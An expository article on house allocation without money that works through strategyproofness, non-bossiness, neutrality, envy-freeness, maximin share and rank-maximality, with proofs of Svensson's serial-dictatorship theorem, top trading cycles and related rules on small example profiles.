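# House Allocation: Truthful Rules, Rank-Maximal Outcomes and Maximin-Share Fairness

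## The allocation problem and the properties a rule can have

House allocation is the problem of assigning indivisible objects to people, one each, based on their rankings of the objects and without using money. The same problem arises when a university assigns dormitory rooms or a firm assigns offices in a new building. Economists have studied it since the 1970s, and computer scientists joined them later. Researchers usually list the properties a good assignment rule should have, then determine which rules, if any, have them.

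Pycia and Ünver (2016), in *Arrovian Efficiency in Allocation of Discrete Resources*, describe Pareto efficiency and strategyproofness as the central aims in problems such as dorm allocation and school choice. An allocation is Pareto efficient if no one could do better without someone else doing worse. A rule is strategyproof if no one can gain by misreporting a preference. Much of the theory concerns what happens when a designer requires more than these two properties.

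### One house each

A housing office must assign three dormitory rooms to three students, using only each student's ranking of the rooms. It cannot charge extra for a room with a balcony or divide a room among the students.

Kamiyama, Manurangsi and Suksompong (2021), in *On the Complexity of Fair House Allocation*, state the general problem for n agents and m houses, where m is at least n. Every agent receives exactly one house, and no two agents share a house. In the version that matters here, each agent's ranking is strict, so there are no ties. A list of rankings, one for each agent, is a *profile*. The following small profile is enough to show most of the definitions at work, with the best object first:

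- a1 ranks g1, g2, g3
- a2 ranks g1, g2, g3
- a3 ranks g2, g3, g1

Agents a1 and a2 have the same ranking but must receive different houses, so one of them will prefer the other's house, and nothing in their reports can justify the difference. Feng and Coreno (2024) observe in *Breaking Ties among Equals* that every deterministic rule for assigning houses therefore includes some method of breaking such ties, even if the designer did not intend one. A lottery could give both agents the same chances, but one of them would still end up with the worse house.

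### Several goods each

In an inheritance, one heir may receive several items, so a model that gives each agent exactly one good does not fit. *Fair and Efficient Allocations under Lexicographic Preferences* (Hosseini, Sikdar and colleagues, 2020) uses a wider model in which an agent may receive any number of goods, including none, and every good goes to an agent. With three agents and three goods, there are 27 such allocations, of which only six give each agent exactly one good.

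A ranking of single goods does not determine whether a1 would rather have g1 alone or g2 and g3 together. Hosseini and colleagues fill this gap by assuming *lexicographic preferences*, meaning that an agent ignores the goods two bundles share and prefers the bundle that holds the best remaining good. For example, a1 prefers {g1, g2} to {g1, g3} because both contain g1 and a1 ranks g2 above g3. It also prefers {g1} to {g2, g3} because the bundles share no goods and g1 is the best of the three. Formally, an agent prefers X to Y exactly when X contains some good g that Y lacks, and every good in Y that the agent ranks above g is also in X.

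This gives a1 a complete order over all eight bundles: {g1, g2, g3}, {g1, g2}, {g1, g3}, {g1}, {g2, g3}, {g2}, {g3}, and the empty bundle. Valuing g1, g2 and g3 at 8, 4 and 2 points and adding them up gives the same order, because each good is then worth more than all the lower-ranked ones combined.

Hosseini and colleagues give the example of an heir who wants the house above all, perhaps for sentimental reasons, then the car, then the appliances. The assumption is strong because it excludes an heir who would give up the house for the car and every appliance together. But it also means that agents have very little to report. Twenty goods make more than a million possible bundles, but an agent's ranking of the twenty goods determines how the agent compares all those bundles.

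### Rules and Pareto optimality

A *rule*, which economists also call a mechanism, is a function that assigns one allocation to every possible profile of reported rankings. Three agents with six possible rankings each can produce 216 profiles, and the rule must specify an allocation for all of them. The first candidate is serial dictatorship, in which agents pick their favourite remaining house in an order fixed in advance. With the order a1, a2, a3, it gives g1 to a1, g2 to a2 and g3 to a3.

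Some properties are defined for a single allocation, and a rule has such a property if every allocation it produces does. One of these is Pareto optimality, also called Pareto efficiency. An allocation is *Pareto optimal* if no other allocation is better for someone and worse for no one. Suppose a1 holds g2, a2 holds g3 and a3 holds g1. Then a1 and a3 would both gain by swapping, so this allocation is not Pareto optimal. Sometimes an improvement requires a cycle of exchanges among three or more agents, so checking pairs is not always enough.

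Pareto optimality appeals to a designer because an office that ignores such a swap misses a chance to make two people better off without making anyone worse off. But it is a weak standard, since in the several-goods model even giving all three goods to a1 is Pareto optimal. Any change would take something away from a1.

### Truthfulness, neutrality and non-bossiness

Other properties concern how a rule's outcome changes with the reports. A rule is *strategyproof*, or truthful, if no agent can get a better result by reporting a false ranking, whatever the others report.

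A rule that has agents pick in turns can fail this test. Suppose a1 picks a good, then a3, then a1 again, and the reported rankings determine the picks. If everyone is honest, a1 takes g1, a3 takes g2, and a1 takes g3. But a3 ranks g1 last, so a1 can wait to take it. If a1 reports g2 first and g1 second, it takes g2, a3 takes g3, and a1 then takes g1, ending with {g1, g2} instead of {g1, g3}.

A designer chooses a rule for how it allocates houses when agents report their true preferences. If agents have reason to lie, the rule may be applied to false preferences instead. A truthful rule also spares agents the effort of guessing what others will report, which well-informed applicants tend to do better.

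*Neutrality* means that renaming the objects renames the result in the same way and changes nothing else. If a neutral rule gives g1, g2 and g3 to a1, a2 and a3 respectively, it must give them g3, g2 and g1 after the names g1 and g3 are swapped throughout the profile. A rule that lets a1 pick first, followed by a2 if a1 took g1 and by a3 otherwise, is not neutral because it treats the label g1 specially. For example, suppose a1 ranks g1 first and the other two agents prefer g2 to g3. Before the swap, a1 takes g1, and a2 picks second and takes g2. After the swap, a1 takes g3, so a3 picks second and takes g2, which leaves a2 with g1.

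Designers want neutrality when they have no reason to treat one object differently from another. A housing office that reserves a ground-floor room for someone who cannot climb stairs has such a reason, so its rule would not be neutral. Neutrality does not require equal treatment of agents, so a rule that always lets a1 choose first can be neutral.

A rule is *non-bossy* if no agent can change what others get without changing what it gets itself. Feng and Coreno describe a simple bossy rule, adapted slightly here to the profile above. Agent a1 always picks first. If a1 ranks g2 second, a2 picks next; otherwise a3 does. With the true rankings, a1 gets g1, a2 gets g2 and a3 gets g3. If a1 instead reports g1, g3, g2, it still gets g1, but a3 gets g2 and a2 gets g3. The rule is truthful and Pareto optimal, but it is bossy because a1's second choice determines the order of the other two agents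 without affecting which house a1 gets.

### Is non-bossiness worth wanting?

Mark Satterthwaite and Hugo Sonnenschein introduced non-bossiness in 1981, and many later results rely on it. Researchers disagree about whether it is desirable in itself. In *Non-bossiness*, Thomson (2014) complains that most authors treat the answer as self-evident, and he examines the justifications one at a time.

The term "bossy" is misleading. The standard model assumes that agents care only about their own assignment, so a "bossy" agent gains nothing from influencing what others receive, whereas a bossy person in the ordinary sense enjoys ordering others about. Dictatorial rules are also typically non-bossy.

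Collusion looks like a better reason to require non-bossiness. Under the bossy rule above, a3 could offer a1 a small payment to reverse the lower part of its ranking. a1 would lose nothing by lying, and a3 would get g2 instead of g3. Thomson replies that anyone worried about such deals should also consider other schemes, such as two agents lying together or one accepting a worse house in return for compensation, and that stronger properties rule out each scheme directly. For house allocation, this objection has a partial answer. *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms* (2020) credits Szilvia Pápai with the proof, published in 2000, that a truthful and non-bossy rule is also safe against groups: no coalition can misreport so that some members gain and none lose. Thomson would then prefer to require group strategyproofness by name, but in house allocation this would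 leave the set of rules unchanged. Side payments remain a separate problem.

Another defence of non-bossiness drops the assumption that agents are indifferent to each other. In *Nonbossy Mechanisms*, Paes Leme, Schneider and Zhang (2023) consider agents with hidden secondary goals, which matter only when the agent's own result is unaffected. Their example is a broker who acts for two buyers and must do the best for each, but who breaks ties between equally good bids for one client in favour of the other. Their model has payments, but the core of the argument carries over to houses with strict rankings. Under a truthful rule, a lie that changes the liar's own house makes the liar worse off. If the rule is also non-bossy, a lie that doesn't change the liar's house doesn't change anyone else's either. An agent can therefore help or harm others by lying only if the agent also ends up with a worse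 house.

The property can also be defended on grounds of fairness. According to one idea of solidarity, when one agent's preferences change, the others should all gain or all lose. If that agent's assignment stays the same, an efficient rule has the same remaining objects to divide among the same people, so it cannot make them all better off or all worse off, and no one's assignment should change. *Rawlsian Assignments* (2022) makes a related case from leximin reasoning, which puts the worst-off person first, then the next worst-off, and so on. Thomson accepts the link with solidarity but thinks it is too weak to justify the property, because someone who cares about solidarity has no reason to limit it to the case in which the agent whose preferences changed keeps the same assignment.

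In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The runner-up can change the winner's payment while still receiving and paying nothing, so this much-admired truthful rule is bossy. So is deferred acceptance, the standard truthful method for assigning pupils to schools that have their own priorities. Thomson also counts the loss of such rules against non-bossiness. Paes Leme and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the same auction, because a runner-up who wishes the winner well should bid zero, and honest bidding then breaks down.

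Thomson does grant that non-bossiness helps with proofs, because it narrows the class of rules enough for researchers to describe it. He hopes they will later manage without it. Many other properties imply non-bossiness, so a rule that violates it also lacks all of those. His verdict covers a wide range of economic models, and it seems too harsh for house allocation. With strict rankings and one house each, non-bossiness prevents an agent from changing its report to help someone else while keeping the same house. Together with truthfulness, it also prevents groups from gaining by lying together. It doesn't make a rule fair, since a rule can satisfy it even if the same agent always picks last.

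### Envy and its weaker forms

An allocation is *envy-free* if every agent likes its own bundle at least as much as anyone else's, so no agent has reason to ask for another's bundle instead. In either model, no allocation of all the goods is envy-free on the example profile, because a1 and a2 both want g1 most, and whichever of them does not get it envies the agent who does.

When there are more houses than agents, leaving a popular house empty can prevent envy. Suppose two agents both like x best, but one ranks y second and the other ranks z second. If the first gets y and the second gets z, neither envies the other, but their favorite house stays empty.

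Exact envy-freeness is often impossible, so researchers have defined approximate versions. These allow envy if it would disappear when the envied bundle is hypothetically made a little smaller.

- *EF1*: any envy disappears after removing some one good from the envied bundle.
- *EFk*: any envy disappears after removing some k goods, or fewer.
- *EFX*: any envy disappears after removing any single good, whichever one it is.

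Suppose a1 holds {g1, g3}, a2 holds {g2} and a3 holds nothing. Agent a2 envies a1. Removing g1 leaves a1 with g3, which a2 likes less than g2, so the EF1 condition holds between these two agents. If only g3 is removed, a2 still envies a1, so EFX fails. Agent a3 envies a1 until both goods are removed, so the allocation as a whole is EF2 but not EF1.

EFX is the strictest of the three, and Hosseini and colleagues call it arguably the closest counterpart of envy-freeness for indivisible goods. The three conditions are useful only when agents can receive several goods. If each agent gets one house, all three hold trivially, because removing the envied agent's only house leaves nothing to envy.

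An agent's *maximin share*, or MMS, is the best bundle it can guarantee itself if it divides the goods into as many bundles as there are agents and receives the worst one. An allocation satisfies the standard if every agent receives a bundle at least as good as its own maximin share, so agents are not compared with each other. In the example profile, a1 does best by making three bundles of one good each, since any other division leaves a bundle empty. The worst of the three is {g3}, so that is a1's maximin share, and a2's as well. For a3 it is {g1}. Any agent who receives a good therefore gets at least its maximin share, but a3 in the last example receives nothing and does not.

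A designer may like maximin-share fairness because it gives each agent a guarantee that depends only on that agent's own ranking and the number of agents, n. It is a weak requirement when each agent gets one house. Feng and Coreno point out that the maximin share is then the agent's nth-ranked house, and that a rule meets the standard if it never leaves a house vacant when some agent prefers it to their own.

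### Signatures and rank-maximality

Many allocations can be Pareto optimal, so a housing office may want a way to choose among them. One approach is to count how many people got their first choice, how many got their second, and so on. These counts, in order, form the allocation's *signature*. A *rank-maximal* allocation grants as many first choices as possible, then as many second choices as possible without reducing the number of first choices, and so on. *AUPCR Maximizing Matchings* (2017) traces the idea to Robert Irving, who called such allocations "greedy matchings".

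The term means different things in the two models. With one house each, the search for the best signature covers only one-to-one assignments. On the example profile there are six:

| a1 | a2 | a3 | Signature | Pareto optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | g3 | g2 | (2, 0, 1) | yes |
| g3 | g1 | g2 | (2, 0, 1) | yes |
| g1 | g2 | g3 | (1, 2, 0) | yes |
| g2 | g1 | g3 | (1, 2, 0) | yes |
| g2 | g3 | g1 | (0, 1, 2) | no |
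| g3 | g2 | g1 | (0, 1, 2) | no |

The first two assignments are rank-maximal. In both, agent a3 gets g2, one of the other two agents gets g1, and the remaining agent gets g3, its last choice.

In the several-goods model the search covers all 27 allocations, and an agent can count more than once in the signature. Each good adds one entry, at the rank its owner gives it, so the designer can place each good separately, giving it to an agent who ranks it at least as high as anyone else does. Both a1 and a2 rank g1 first, so either may have it. Agent a3 ranks g2 first and g3 second, higher than the others rank them, so a3 gets both. The signature is (2, 1, 0), which beats (2, 0, 1), but either a1 or a2 gets nothing. A single agent can get every good only when all the agents have the same ranking, and in that case every way of handing out all the goods is rank-maximal. With one house each, the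 designer cannot place g3 separately, because a3 already has a house.

Rank-maximality is attractive because it is stronger than Pareto optimality and easy to explain: a housing office can tell applicants that as many people as possible got their first choice. But the standard also contains a value judgement, because one extra first choice outweighs any number of second choices. In the table, (2, 0, 1) beats (1, 2, 0) even though the latter gives nobody their last choice. A more cautious standard, rank efficiency, rejects an allocation only if another gives at least as many agents one of their top k choices for every k, and strictly more for some k. By that test neither signature beats the other, because the first has more agents with their top choice and the second has more with one of their top two. *Improving Welfare in One-sided Matching using Simple Threshold Queries* (2020) lists rank-maximality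 as one of several ways to strengthen Pareto optimality. Another, the "fair matching", first minimises the number of last choices, so it would pick (1, 2, 0). Rank-maximality also conflicts with truthfulness.

### Easy to check, hard to find

A designer who knows which properties to for ask still needs to know whether an allocation with all of them exists for the given rankings, and whether a computer can find out in reasonable time. Computer scientists consider a method fast if its running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows like a fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. Trying every allocation is not fast in this sense. Ten agents and thirty goods already allow 10 to the power of 30 allocations. But a problem with many possible allocations is not necessarily hard, since a clever method may avoid looking at most of them.

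A problem belongs to the class *NP* if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. For instance, it can quickly check whether a given allocation is both rank-maximal and EFX. A problem is *NP-complete* if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated quickly into it, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them. Nobody has published such a method. Maier (2026) notes in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* that most researchers believe none exists, but that nobody has proved this since the question arose in 1971. NP-completeness describes a problem in general, so a particular set of rankings may still be easy to deal with.

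## Choosing a truthful rule when each agent gets one house

A housing office that wants a truthful, non-bossy and neutral rule can choose only the order in which people pick. Svensson (1999), in *Strategy-proof allocation of indivisible goods*, proved that a rule for assigning one house to each agent has all three properties if and only if it is a serial dictatorship. With three agents and three houses, a rule chooses one of six assignments for each of 216 preference profiles, so the number of possible rules has 169 digits. Only six of these rules have all three properties, one for each order of the agents.

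The properties on the office's list imply Pareto optimality, which is not itself on the list. Suppose someone proposes a change to the outcome of a serial dictatorship that would leave nobody worse off. The agent who picked first already has its favourite house, so it must keep that house. The agent who picked second has its favourite of the remaining houses, so it must keep its house too. The same holds for every later agent, so the proposal changes nothing.

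A serial dictatorship has the three properties the office asked for. An agent can't gain by lying, because its report doesn't affect which houses remain when its turn comes, and the rule gives it the remaining house it ranks highest. If a false report leaves the agent with the same house, later agents choose from the same houses and get the same ones. The rule also uses only the positions of houses in the rankings, not their names. It is harder to prove that no other rule has all three properties.

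### Why no other rule qualifies

Feng and Coreno give a short proof of a closely related theorem, and with small changes it also proves Svensson's. The proof relies on *monotonicity*. A rule is monotonic if its outcome stays the same whenever agents change their rankings without moving any house from below their assigned house to above it. For example, an agent who ranks g1, g2, g3 and receives g2 can move g1 to second or last place without affecting anyone's assignment, but moving g3 above g2 might change the outcome.

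Every truthful and non-bossy rule is monotonic. Suppose agent i holds house x and changes its ranking without moving any house from below x to above it. Suppose i then gets a different house y. Under the old ranking, i must prefer x to y, or it would have gained by reporting the new ranking. Under the new ranking, i must prefer y to x, or it would gain by reporting the old one. So y has moved from below x to above it, which contradicts the assumption. Therefore i keeps x, and by non-bossiness everyone else keeps their house. If several agents change their rankings, the same argument applies to them one at a time.

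Next, suppose there are as many houses as agents and everyone submits the same ranking. One agent gets the top house, another gets the second, and so on, which puts the agents in an order. Neutrality makes this order the same for every ranking they might share, because switching to a different common ranking amounts to renaming the houses. The agent who had the old top house gets the new top house, and the others also keep their places. The proof needs neutrality only at profiles where everyone agrees. Feng and Coreno credit Sen and Singh with a 2026 theorem that assumes this weaker form of neutrality.

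If there are more houses than agents, we must also rule out that the rule might leave a good house empty and assign worse ones. Suppose again that everyone has the same ranking, that house x is empty, and that agent i gets y, the house just below x. Now swap x and y in every ranking. By neutrality, i must get x, which has taken y's place. But by monotonicity, i must still get y, because y has only moved up and neither x nor y has moved relative to any other house. This contradiction shows that no agent receives a house ranked just below an unassigned one, so the n agents get the top n houses.

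The remaining profiles are those where the agents disagree. In any such profile, suppose the agents pick houses in the order just found. Their picks, in order, followed by any leftover houses, form a list. If every agent submitted this list as its ranking, the rule would give the first house to the first agent, the second house to the second agent, and so on, so each agent would get the house it picked.

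We now replace the imaginary rankings with the real ones. On the list, the only houses above the kth agent's house are the k − 1 houses that earlier agents took. In the agent's real ranking, earlier agents had already taken every house above the one it picked, since otherwise it would have picked a higher one. Every house above the agent's pick in its real ranking was therefore also above that pick on the list. By monotonicity, the outcome does not change, so the rule gives the same assignment as the serial dictatorship.

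The three-agent profile from the previous section illustrates the last step. Agents a1 and a2 rank g1, g2, g3, while a3 ranks g2, g3, g1. When they pick in the order a1, a2, a3, they get g1, g2 and g3 respectively, so the imaginary profile has all three agents ranking g1, g2, g3. Only a3's ranking has to change to reach the real profile. Its house, g3, is below both g1 and g2 in the imaginary ranking but below only g2 in the real one, so the outcome stays the same.

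Other orders can give other results. If a3 picks before at least one of the other two, it gets g2, and whichever of a1 and a2 picks later is left with g3. Together, the six orders produce all four Pareto optimal assignments of this profile. Cho's lecture notes, *Indivisible Goods Allocation* (2016), give a proof, credited to Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez, that the possible orders produce every Pareto optimal assignment for any profile. Start from any Pareto optimal assignment and draw an arrow from each agent to everyone whose house it would prefer. The arrows cannot form a loop, since each agent in the loop could take the house of the next and all would be better off. The office can therefore order the agents so that each comes after those it envies, and each will then pick the house it has in the starting assignment.

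An office could thus reach any Pareto optimal assignment by choosing the order of turns after seeing the agents' rankings. But the order would then depend on those rankings, and agents might have a reason to lie about them to get an earlier turn.

### Giving up truthfulness

All three requirements are necessary, because dropping any one of them allows other rules. Without truthfulness, for example, the office could call agents in a fixed order and give each one its *worst* remaining house. This rule is neutral and non-bossy for the same reasons as a serial dictatorship. On the example profile, it gives g3 to a1, g2 to a2 and g1 to a3, and a1 and a3 would both gain by swapping. Anyone who understands the rule will submit their ranking in reverse order, and if everyone does, the result is an ordinary serial dictatorship.

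Feng and Coreno give a more sensible example, a rule that guarantees the first agent its top house, the second agent one of its top two, the third one of its top three, and so on. Among the assignments that meet these guarantees, the rule chooses the one with the best signature, breaking any remaining ties in favour of agents earlier in the order. It is Pareto optimal and non-bossy, and it is neutral because it depends only on ranks.

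Suppose a1 and a3 rank the houses g1, g2, g3, and a2 ranks them g2, g3, g1. If everyone is honest, a1 gets g1, a2 gets g2 and a3 gets g3. But a3 can lie by ranking g2 first and g1 second. Under the reported rankings, giving g1 to a1, g2 to a3 and g3 to a2 grants two first choices and a second, while the old assignment grants two first choices and a third. The rule therefore picks the new assignment, and a3 gets its true second choice instead of its last.

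### Giving up non-bossiness

The bossy rule in the previous section depended on whether a1 ranked g2 second, so it was also non-neutral. It therefore does not show that non-bossiness is needed in Svensson's theorem. Hosseini and colleagues describe a neutral bossy rule for four agents. Agents a1 and a2 always pick first and second. If they submit identical rankings, a3 picks before a4; otherwise, a4 picks before a3. The rule is neutral because renaming the houses does not affect whether two rankings are identical. It is also truthful, because a1 and a2 cannot change their own places, and a3 and a4 cannot affect the order.

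Suppose a1 and a2 both rank the houses g1, g2, g3, g4, while a3 and a4 both rank them g3, g4, g1, g2. If all four report honestly, they get g1, g2, g3 and g4 respectively. If a2 instead reports g2, g1, g3, g4, it still gets g2, but a4 picks before a3 and takes g3, which leaves a3 with g4. So a2 can decide whether a3 or a4 gets the better house without changing which house it gets itself.

So a2 and a4 can manipulate the rule together, and any bossy rule allows a joint lie of this kind. A *group strategyproof* rule is safe against such lies, so it must be non-bossy. Conversely, every truthful and non-bossy rule is group strategyproof, as the previous section mentioned, and monotonicity gives a short proof.

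Suppose a group lies, and some of its members gain while none lose. Call the house each member would get under honest reports its honest house, and the house it gets by lying its new house. Now suppose each member instead submits its true ranking with only its new house moved to the top.

Each member already liked its new house at least as much as its honest house, so changing the honest profile to this one moves no house above a member's honest house. Everyone must therefore get the same house as when the group is honest. Compared with the false reports, this profile moves each member's new house to the top, so everyone must also get the same house as when the group lies. The rule cannot produce both assignments, so the group could not have gained.

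Pycia and Ünver (2017), in *Incentive compatible allocation and exchange of discrete resources*, argue that manipulation by groups is a practical concern. Transplant centres and doctors sometimes manipulate the system on behalf of their patients, and there is evidence of coordinated reporting in school choice. Two students may also need the school's approval to swap dormitory rooms afterwards, so coordinating their reports is their only way to get around the rule. A rule that no pair can manipulate is also safe against larger groups, so an office doesn't need to check larger groups separately.

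Non-bossiness also makes it easier to show that an office has made a mistake. Pycia and Ünver (2022), in *Arrovian Efficiency and Auditability in Discrete Mechanism Design*, call a rule *auditable* if anyone can refute a wrong result by comparing it with a single alternative. Suppose an office announces the wrong assignment and a challenger names the correct one. If the rule is auditable, the agents can prove the mistake by each saying whether they prefer their house in the announced assignment or in the correct one, without disclosing the rest of their rankings.

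For example, an office using the order a1, a2, a3 on the three-agent profile should give them g1, g2 and g3. If it announces g1, g3 and g2 instead, a2 can show that this is wrong by revealing only that it prefers g2 to g3, because g2 was still available when a2 picked.

Under the four-agent rule, by contrast, an auditor may need to know whether a1 and a2 submitted exactly the same ranking. Suppose the office wrongly gives g4 to a3 and g3 to a4. Agents a1 and a2 still get the correct houses, so the error doesn't affect them. Agents a3 and a4 both prefer g3 to g4 whichever of them was supposed to pick first, so the auditor can't tell from their preferences who should have g3.

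A truthful rule is auditable exactly when it is non-bossy. If an agent can change other agents' houses without changing its own by altering its report, the rule produces two different assignments that every agent compares the same way before and after the change, so those comparisons cannot show which assignment is correct. Conversely, suppose a truthful and non-bossy rule gives different assignments at two profiles, and every agent compares those assignments the same way at both. If each agent moves its houses from the two assignments to the top of its ranking, with the one it prefers first, monotonicity requires the rule to give both assignments at once, which is impossible.

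This is a better argument for non-bossiness than Thomson allowed for, since it does not depend on collusion or on how agents feel about each other. It matters less when the rankings need not stay private, because the office can then publish them all or show them to an auditor, and anyone with access can check a bossy rule too.

### Giving up neutrality

Dropping neutrality allows far more rules. The simplest ignores the reports and always gives g1 to a1, g2 to a2 and g3 to a3. No agent can influence this constant rule, so it is truthful and non-bossy. It is not neutral, because renaming the houses does not change the assignment, and it is not Pareto optimal, because two agents may each prefer the other's house.

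The constant rule also helps explain why neutrality makes a group strategyproof rule Pareto optimal. Under a neutral rule, every assignment is the outcome at some profile, since renaming the houses can turn any assignment into any other. If the outcome under honest reports were not Pareto optimal, the agents could together submit a profile that produces a better assignment for them, which group strategyproofness does not allow. A constant rule gives the same assignment at every profile, so the agents have no such profile to submit.

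In a sequential dictatorship, who picks next may depend on what earlier agents took. In the previous section's example, a1 picks first, followed by a2 if a1 took g1 and by a3 otherwise. Such a rule is truthful, non-bossy and Pareto optimal. The order depends only on the house a1 takes, so a1 cannot change the order without changing its own house. An office might want this rule if g1 is the only ground-floor room and a2 also has trouble with stairs, because a2 at least gets to choose next if a1 takes the room.

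A different approach is to let agents own houses and trade them. David Gale devised a method for this called *top trading cycles*, which Shapley and Scarf published in 1974. Each agent starts with one house and points to the owner of its favourite house. The owner may be the agent itself. Because the number of agents is finite, following the pointing from agent to agent must lead to a cycle. Each agent in the cycle takes the house it wanted and leaves. The remaining agents then point to the owners of their favourite remaining houses, and the process repeats until no agents remain.

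Suppose that a1 starts with g2, a2 with g3 and a3 with g1, with the usual rankings. Agents a1 and a2 both point to a3, who owns g1, and a3 points to a1, who owns g2. So a1 and a3 swap houses and leave, and a2 keeps g3. If a1 and a2 had started with each other's houses, a2 would have traded with a3, and a1 would have been left with g3. Since a1 and a2 have the same ranking, which of them gets g1 depends only on who starts with g2, the house that a3 wants.

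Lying does not help an agent in this procedure. An agent has no influence on the cycles that form before it leaves, and Pycia and Ünver point out that the set of houses it could obtain never shrinks while it waits. When it leaves, it gets the house it ranks highest among those still available. The rule is not neutral, however. If all three agents have the same ranking, each keeps the house it started with, so a1 gets g2 whether they all rank it first or last.

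Ownership makes sense when people already live in some of the rooms, since nobody can end up with a room they like less than their own. Svensson's paper has a second theorem for the case where each agent starts with a house. Top trading cycles is then the only rule that is truthful and Pareto optimal and never leaves anyone worse off than before.

One agent can also own several houses while others own none. Cho gives an example that resembles a serial dictatorship. If a1 ranks g1 first, a1 picks first and a2 second. Otherwise, a2 picks first and a1 second. Everyone else picks after them in a fixed order. a1 can't gain by falsely ranking g1 first, because it would then get g1, which is at best its second choice. If it tells the truth, it picks second and still gets one of its top two houses.

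The same rule can be described as a trading process. Agent a1 starts out owning g1, and a2 owns all the other houses. If a1 likes g1 best, it keeps that house. If a1 wants one of a2's houses and a2 wants g1, they swap. If both want houses that a2 owns, a2 takes its favourite, and a1 inherits the rest and chooses from them. Once both have left, the next agent inherits whatever remains.

*Strategyproof Assignment by Hierarchical Exchange* (Pápai, 2000) studied all the rules of this kind. In hierarchical exchange, every remaining house has an owner at each stage, and agents trade in cycles as before. When an owner leaves, its unused houses pass to other agents according to a plan the designer set in advance. Agents keep the houses they own until they leave. The designer can invent the ownership rights as part of the rule, so agents don't need to own anything in reality. A serial dictatorship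 is the special case where one agent owns every house, leaves with one, and passes the rest to the next agent in line.

Pápai proved that the hierarchical exchange rules are exactly the rules that are group strategyproof, Pareto optimal and *reallocation-proof*. The last property prevents two agents from lying and then swapping the houses they receive so that one gains and neither loses, when neither could have changed its own house by lying alone.

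Pycia and Ünver determined which rules are group strategyproof and Pareto optimal when this extra condition is dropped. These rules, which they call *trading cycles*, add *brokers* to the trading procedure. A broker controls a house and can trade it for another one, but cannot take it for itself while there are other owners to trade with. At any stage, at most one house can have a broker, and the broker controls no other house.

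On the example profile, suppose a1 is the broker of g1, a2 owns g2 and a3 owns g3. Agent a1 wants g1 but cannot point to it, so it points to its second choice, g2. Agent a2 points to g1, and a3 points to g2. Agents a1 and a2 then trade, and a3 keeps g3. The outcome is Pareto optimal, because a1 could only get g1 at a2's expense.

No hierarchical exchange rule works this way. Suppose all three agents rank g1 first, g2 second and g3 third. Then a1 trades with a2, who gets g1. If a1 ranks g3 second instead, it trades with a3, who gets g1. Everyone ranks g1 first in both cases, so a hierarchical exchange rule would give g1 to its initial owner both times.

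Pycia and Ünver proved that a rule is group strategyproof and Pareto optimal if and only if it is a trading cycles rule. The difficult part was showing that every such rule involves owners and brokers, even if it isn't defined in those terms. They showed that each house starts with either an owner, the one agent who gets the house whenever that agent ranks it first, or a broker, the one agent who gets its second choice whenever everybody ranks the house first. The same holds for the remaining houses at each later stage. In *Arrovian Efficiency and Auditability in the Allocation of Discrete Resources* (2020), they add that trading cycles rules are also exactly the rules that are truthful, Pareto optimal and auditable.

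Svensson's theorem follows from this more general result. Under a neutral rule, an agent who owns one house at the start must own all of them, because the rule does not depend on the houses' names. For the same reason, if one house had a broker then every house would, but at most one house can have a broker at a time. So a single agent owns every house and picks first. The same reasoning applies to the next agent to pick, who must be the same whichever house the first one took.

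An office has good reason to give up neutrality and treat rooms differently if it has existing tenants or rooms with special uses. Trade among owners is then an attractive alternative to a fixed order. If the rooms are new and unclaimed, the office would have to invent ownership rights, which might seem as arbitrary as a fixed order. Brokers are harder to justify to applicants, although Pycia and Ünver give an example where a rule with a broker distributes benefits more equally than any hierarchical exchange rule.

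### Treating equal reports consistently

Feng and Coreno characterize serial dictatorship using a condition about agents instead of neutrality. *Fair treatment of equals* requires that, for any two agents, the same one gets the better house whenever their rankings are identical, whatever ranking they share and whatever the other agents report. A rule is *non-wasteful* if no agent prefers an empty house to its own, which holds automatically when there are as many houses as agents. Feng and Coreno prove that serial dictatorships are exactly the rules that are truthful, non-wasteful and fair to equals in this sense.

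The theorem does not assume non-bossiness, and its proof is shorter than the one above. Fair treatment of equals puts the agents in an order of priority. Suppose the top agent does not get its favourite house. Because the rule is non-wasteful, some other agent j has it. Let j copy the top agent's ranking. Since the rule is truthful, j still gets the house, because otherwise an agent whose true ranking is the copied one could gain by submitting j's old ranking. The two agents then have the same ranking, but the one with lower priority has the better house, which contradicts the order of priority. So the top agent gets its favourite house, and the same argument works for the next agent with the houses that remain.

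The bossy four-agent rule fails this condition. Agents a3 and a4 submit the same ranking, and which of them gets g3 depends on what a2 reports. Top trading cycles also fails it. If a1 owns g1 and a2 owns g2, then a1 does better than a2 when everyone ranks g1 first and g2 second, but worse when everyone swaps those two houses.

A weaker condition, *pairwise tie-breaking*, allows the favoured agent to depend on what others report but not on the ranking that the two agents share. The rules that satisfy it along with truthfulness, non-bossiness and non-wastefulness are exactly the sequential dictatorships. Sequential dictatorships have a drawback that serial dictatorships avoid, as shown by the earlier rule where a2 picks second only if a1 took g1. If everyone ranks g1, g2, g3, then a2 gets g2. If a1 instead ranks g2 first, it takes g2, a3 picks next and takes g1, and a2 is left with g3.

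Agent a2 is worse off even though it now has less competition for its favourite house. This cannot happen under a serial dictatorship, because the kth agent gets at least its kth choice, which is what it would get if everyone shared its ranking. Feng and Coreno show, again without assuming non-bossiness, that serial dictatorships are the only rules that combine this guarantee for every agent with truthfulness, non-wastefulness and pairwise tie-breaking.

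Fair treatment of equals is easy to defend if the order reflects a reason such as seniority, waiting time or urgency. A housing office can then tell an applicant that someone with the same preferences got the better room because they had waited longer. Without such a reason, the condition only makes the rule consistent, and the same person loses every tie.

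## Drawing the order of agents at random

Under a serial dictatorship, whoever comes first in the order always gets their favourite house, and by Svensson's theorem a designer can choose only the order. If a housing office has no reason to put one applicant ahead of another, it can draw the order by lot, with every order equally likely. Economists call this rule *random serial dictatorship*, or random priority. *Random Serial Dictatorship is √2-Envy-Free* (Connor, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the most common methods for assigning dormitory rooms. Organizers also use it to allocate tickets for oversubscribed shows and games.

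On the three-agent profile, a1 and a2 rank the houses g1, g2, g3, and a3 ranks them g2, g3, g1. The six orders give these results:

| Order | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1, a2, a3 | g1 | g2 | g3 |
| a1, a3, a2 | g1 | g3 | g2 |
| a2, a1, a3 | g2 | g1 | g3 |
| a2, a3, a1 | g3 | g1 | g2 |
| a3, a1, a2 | g1 | g3 | g2 |
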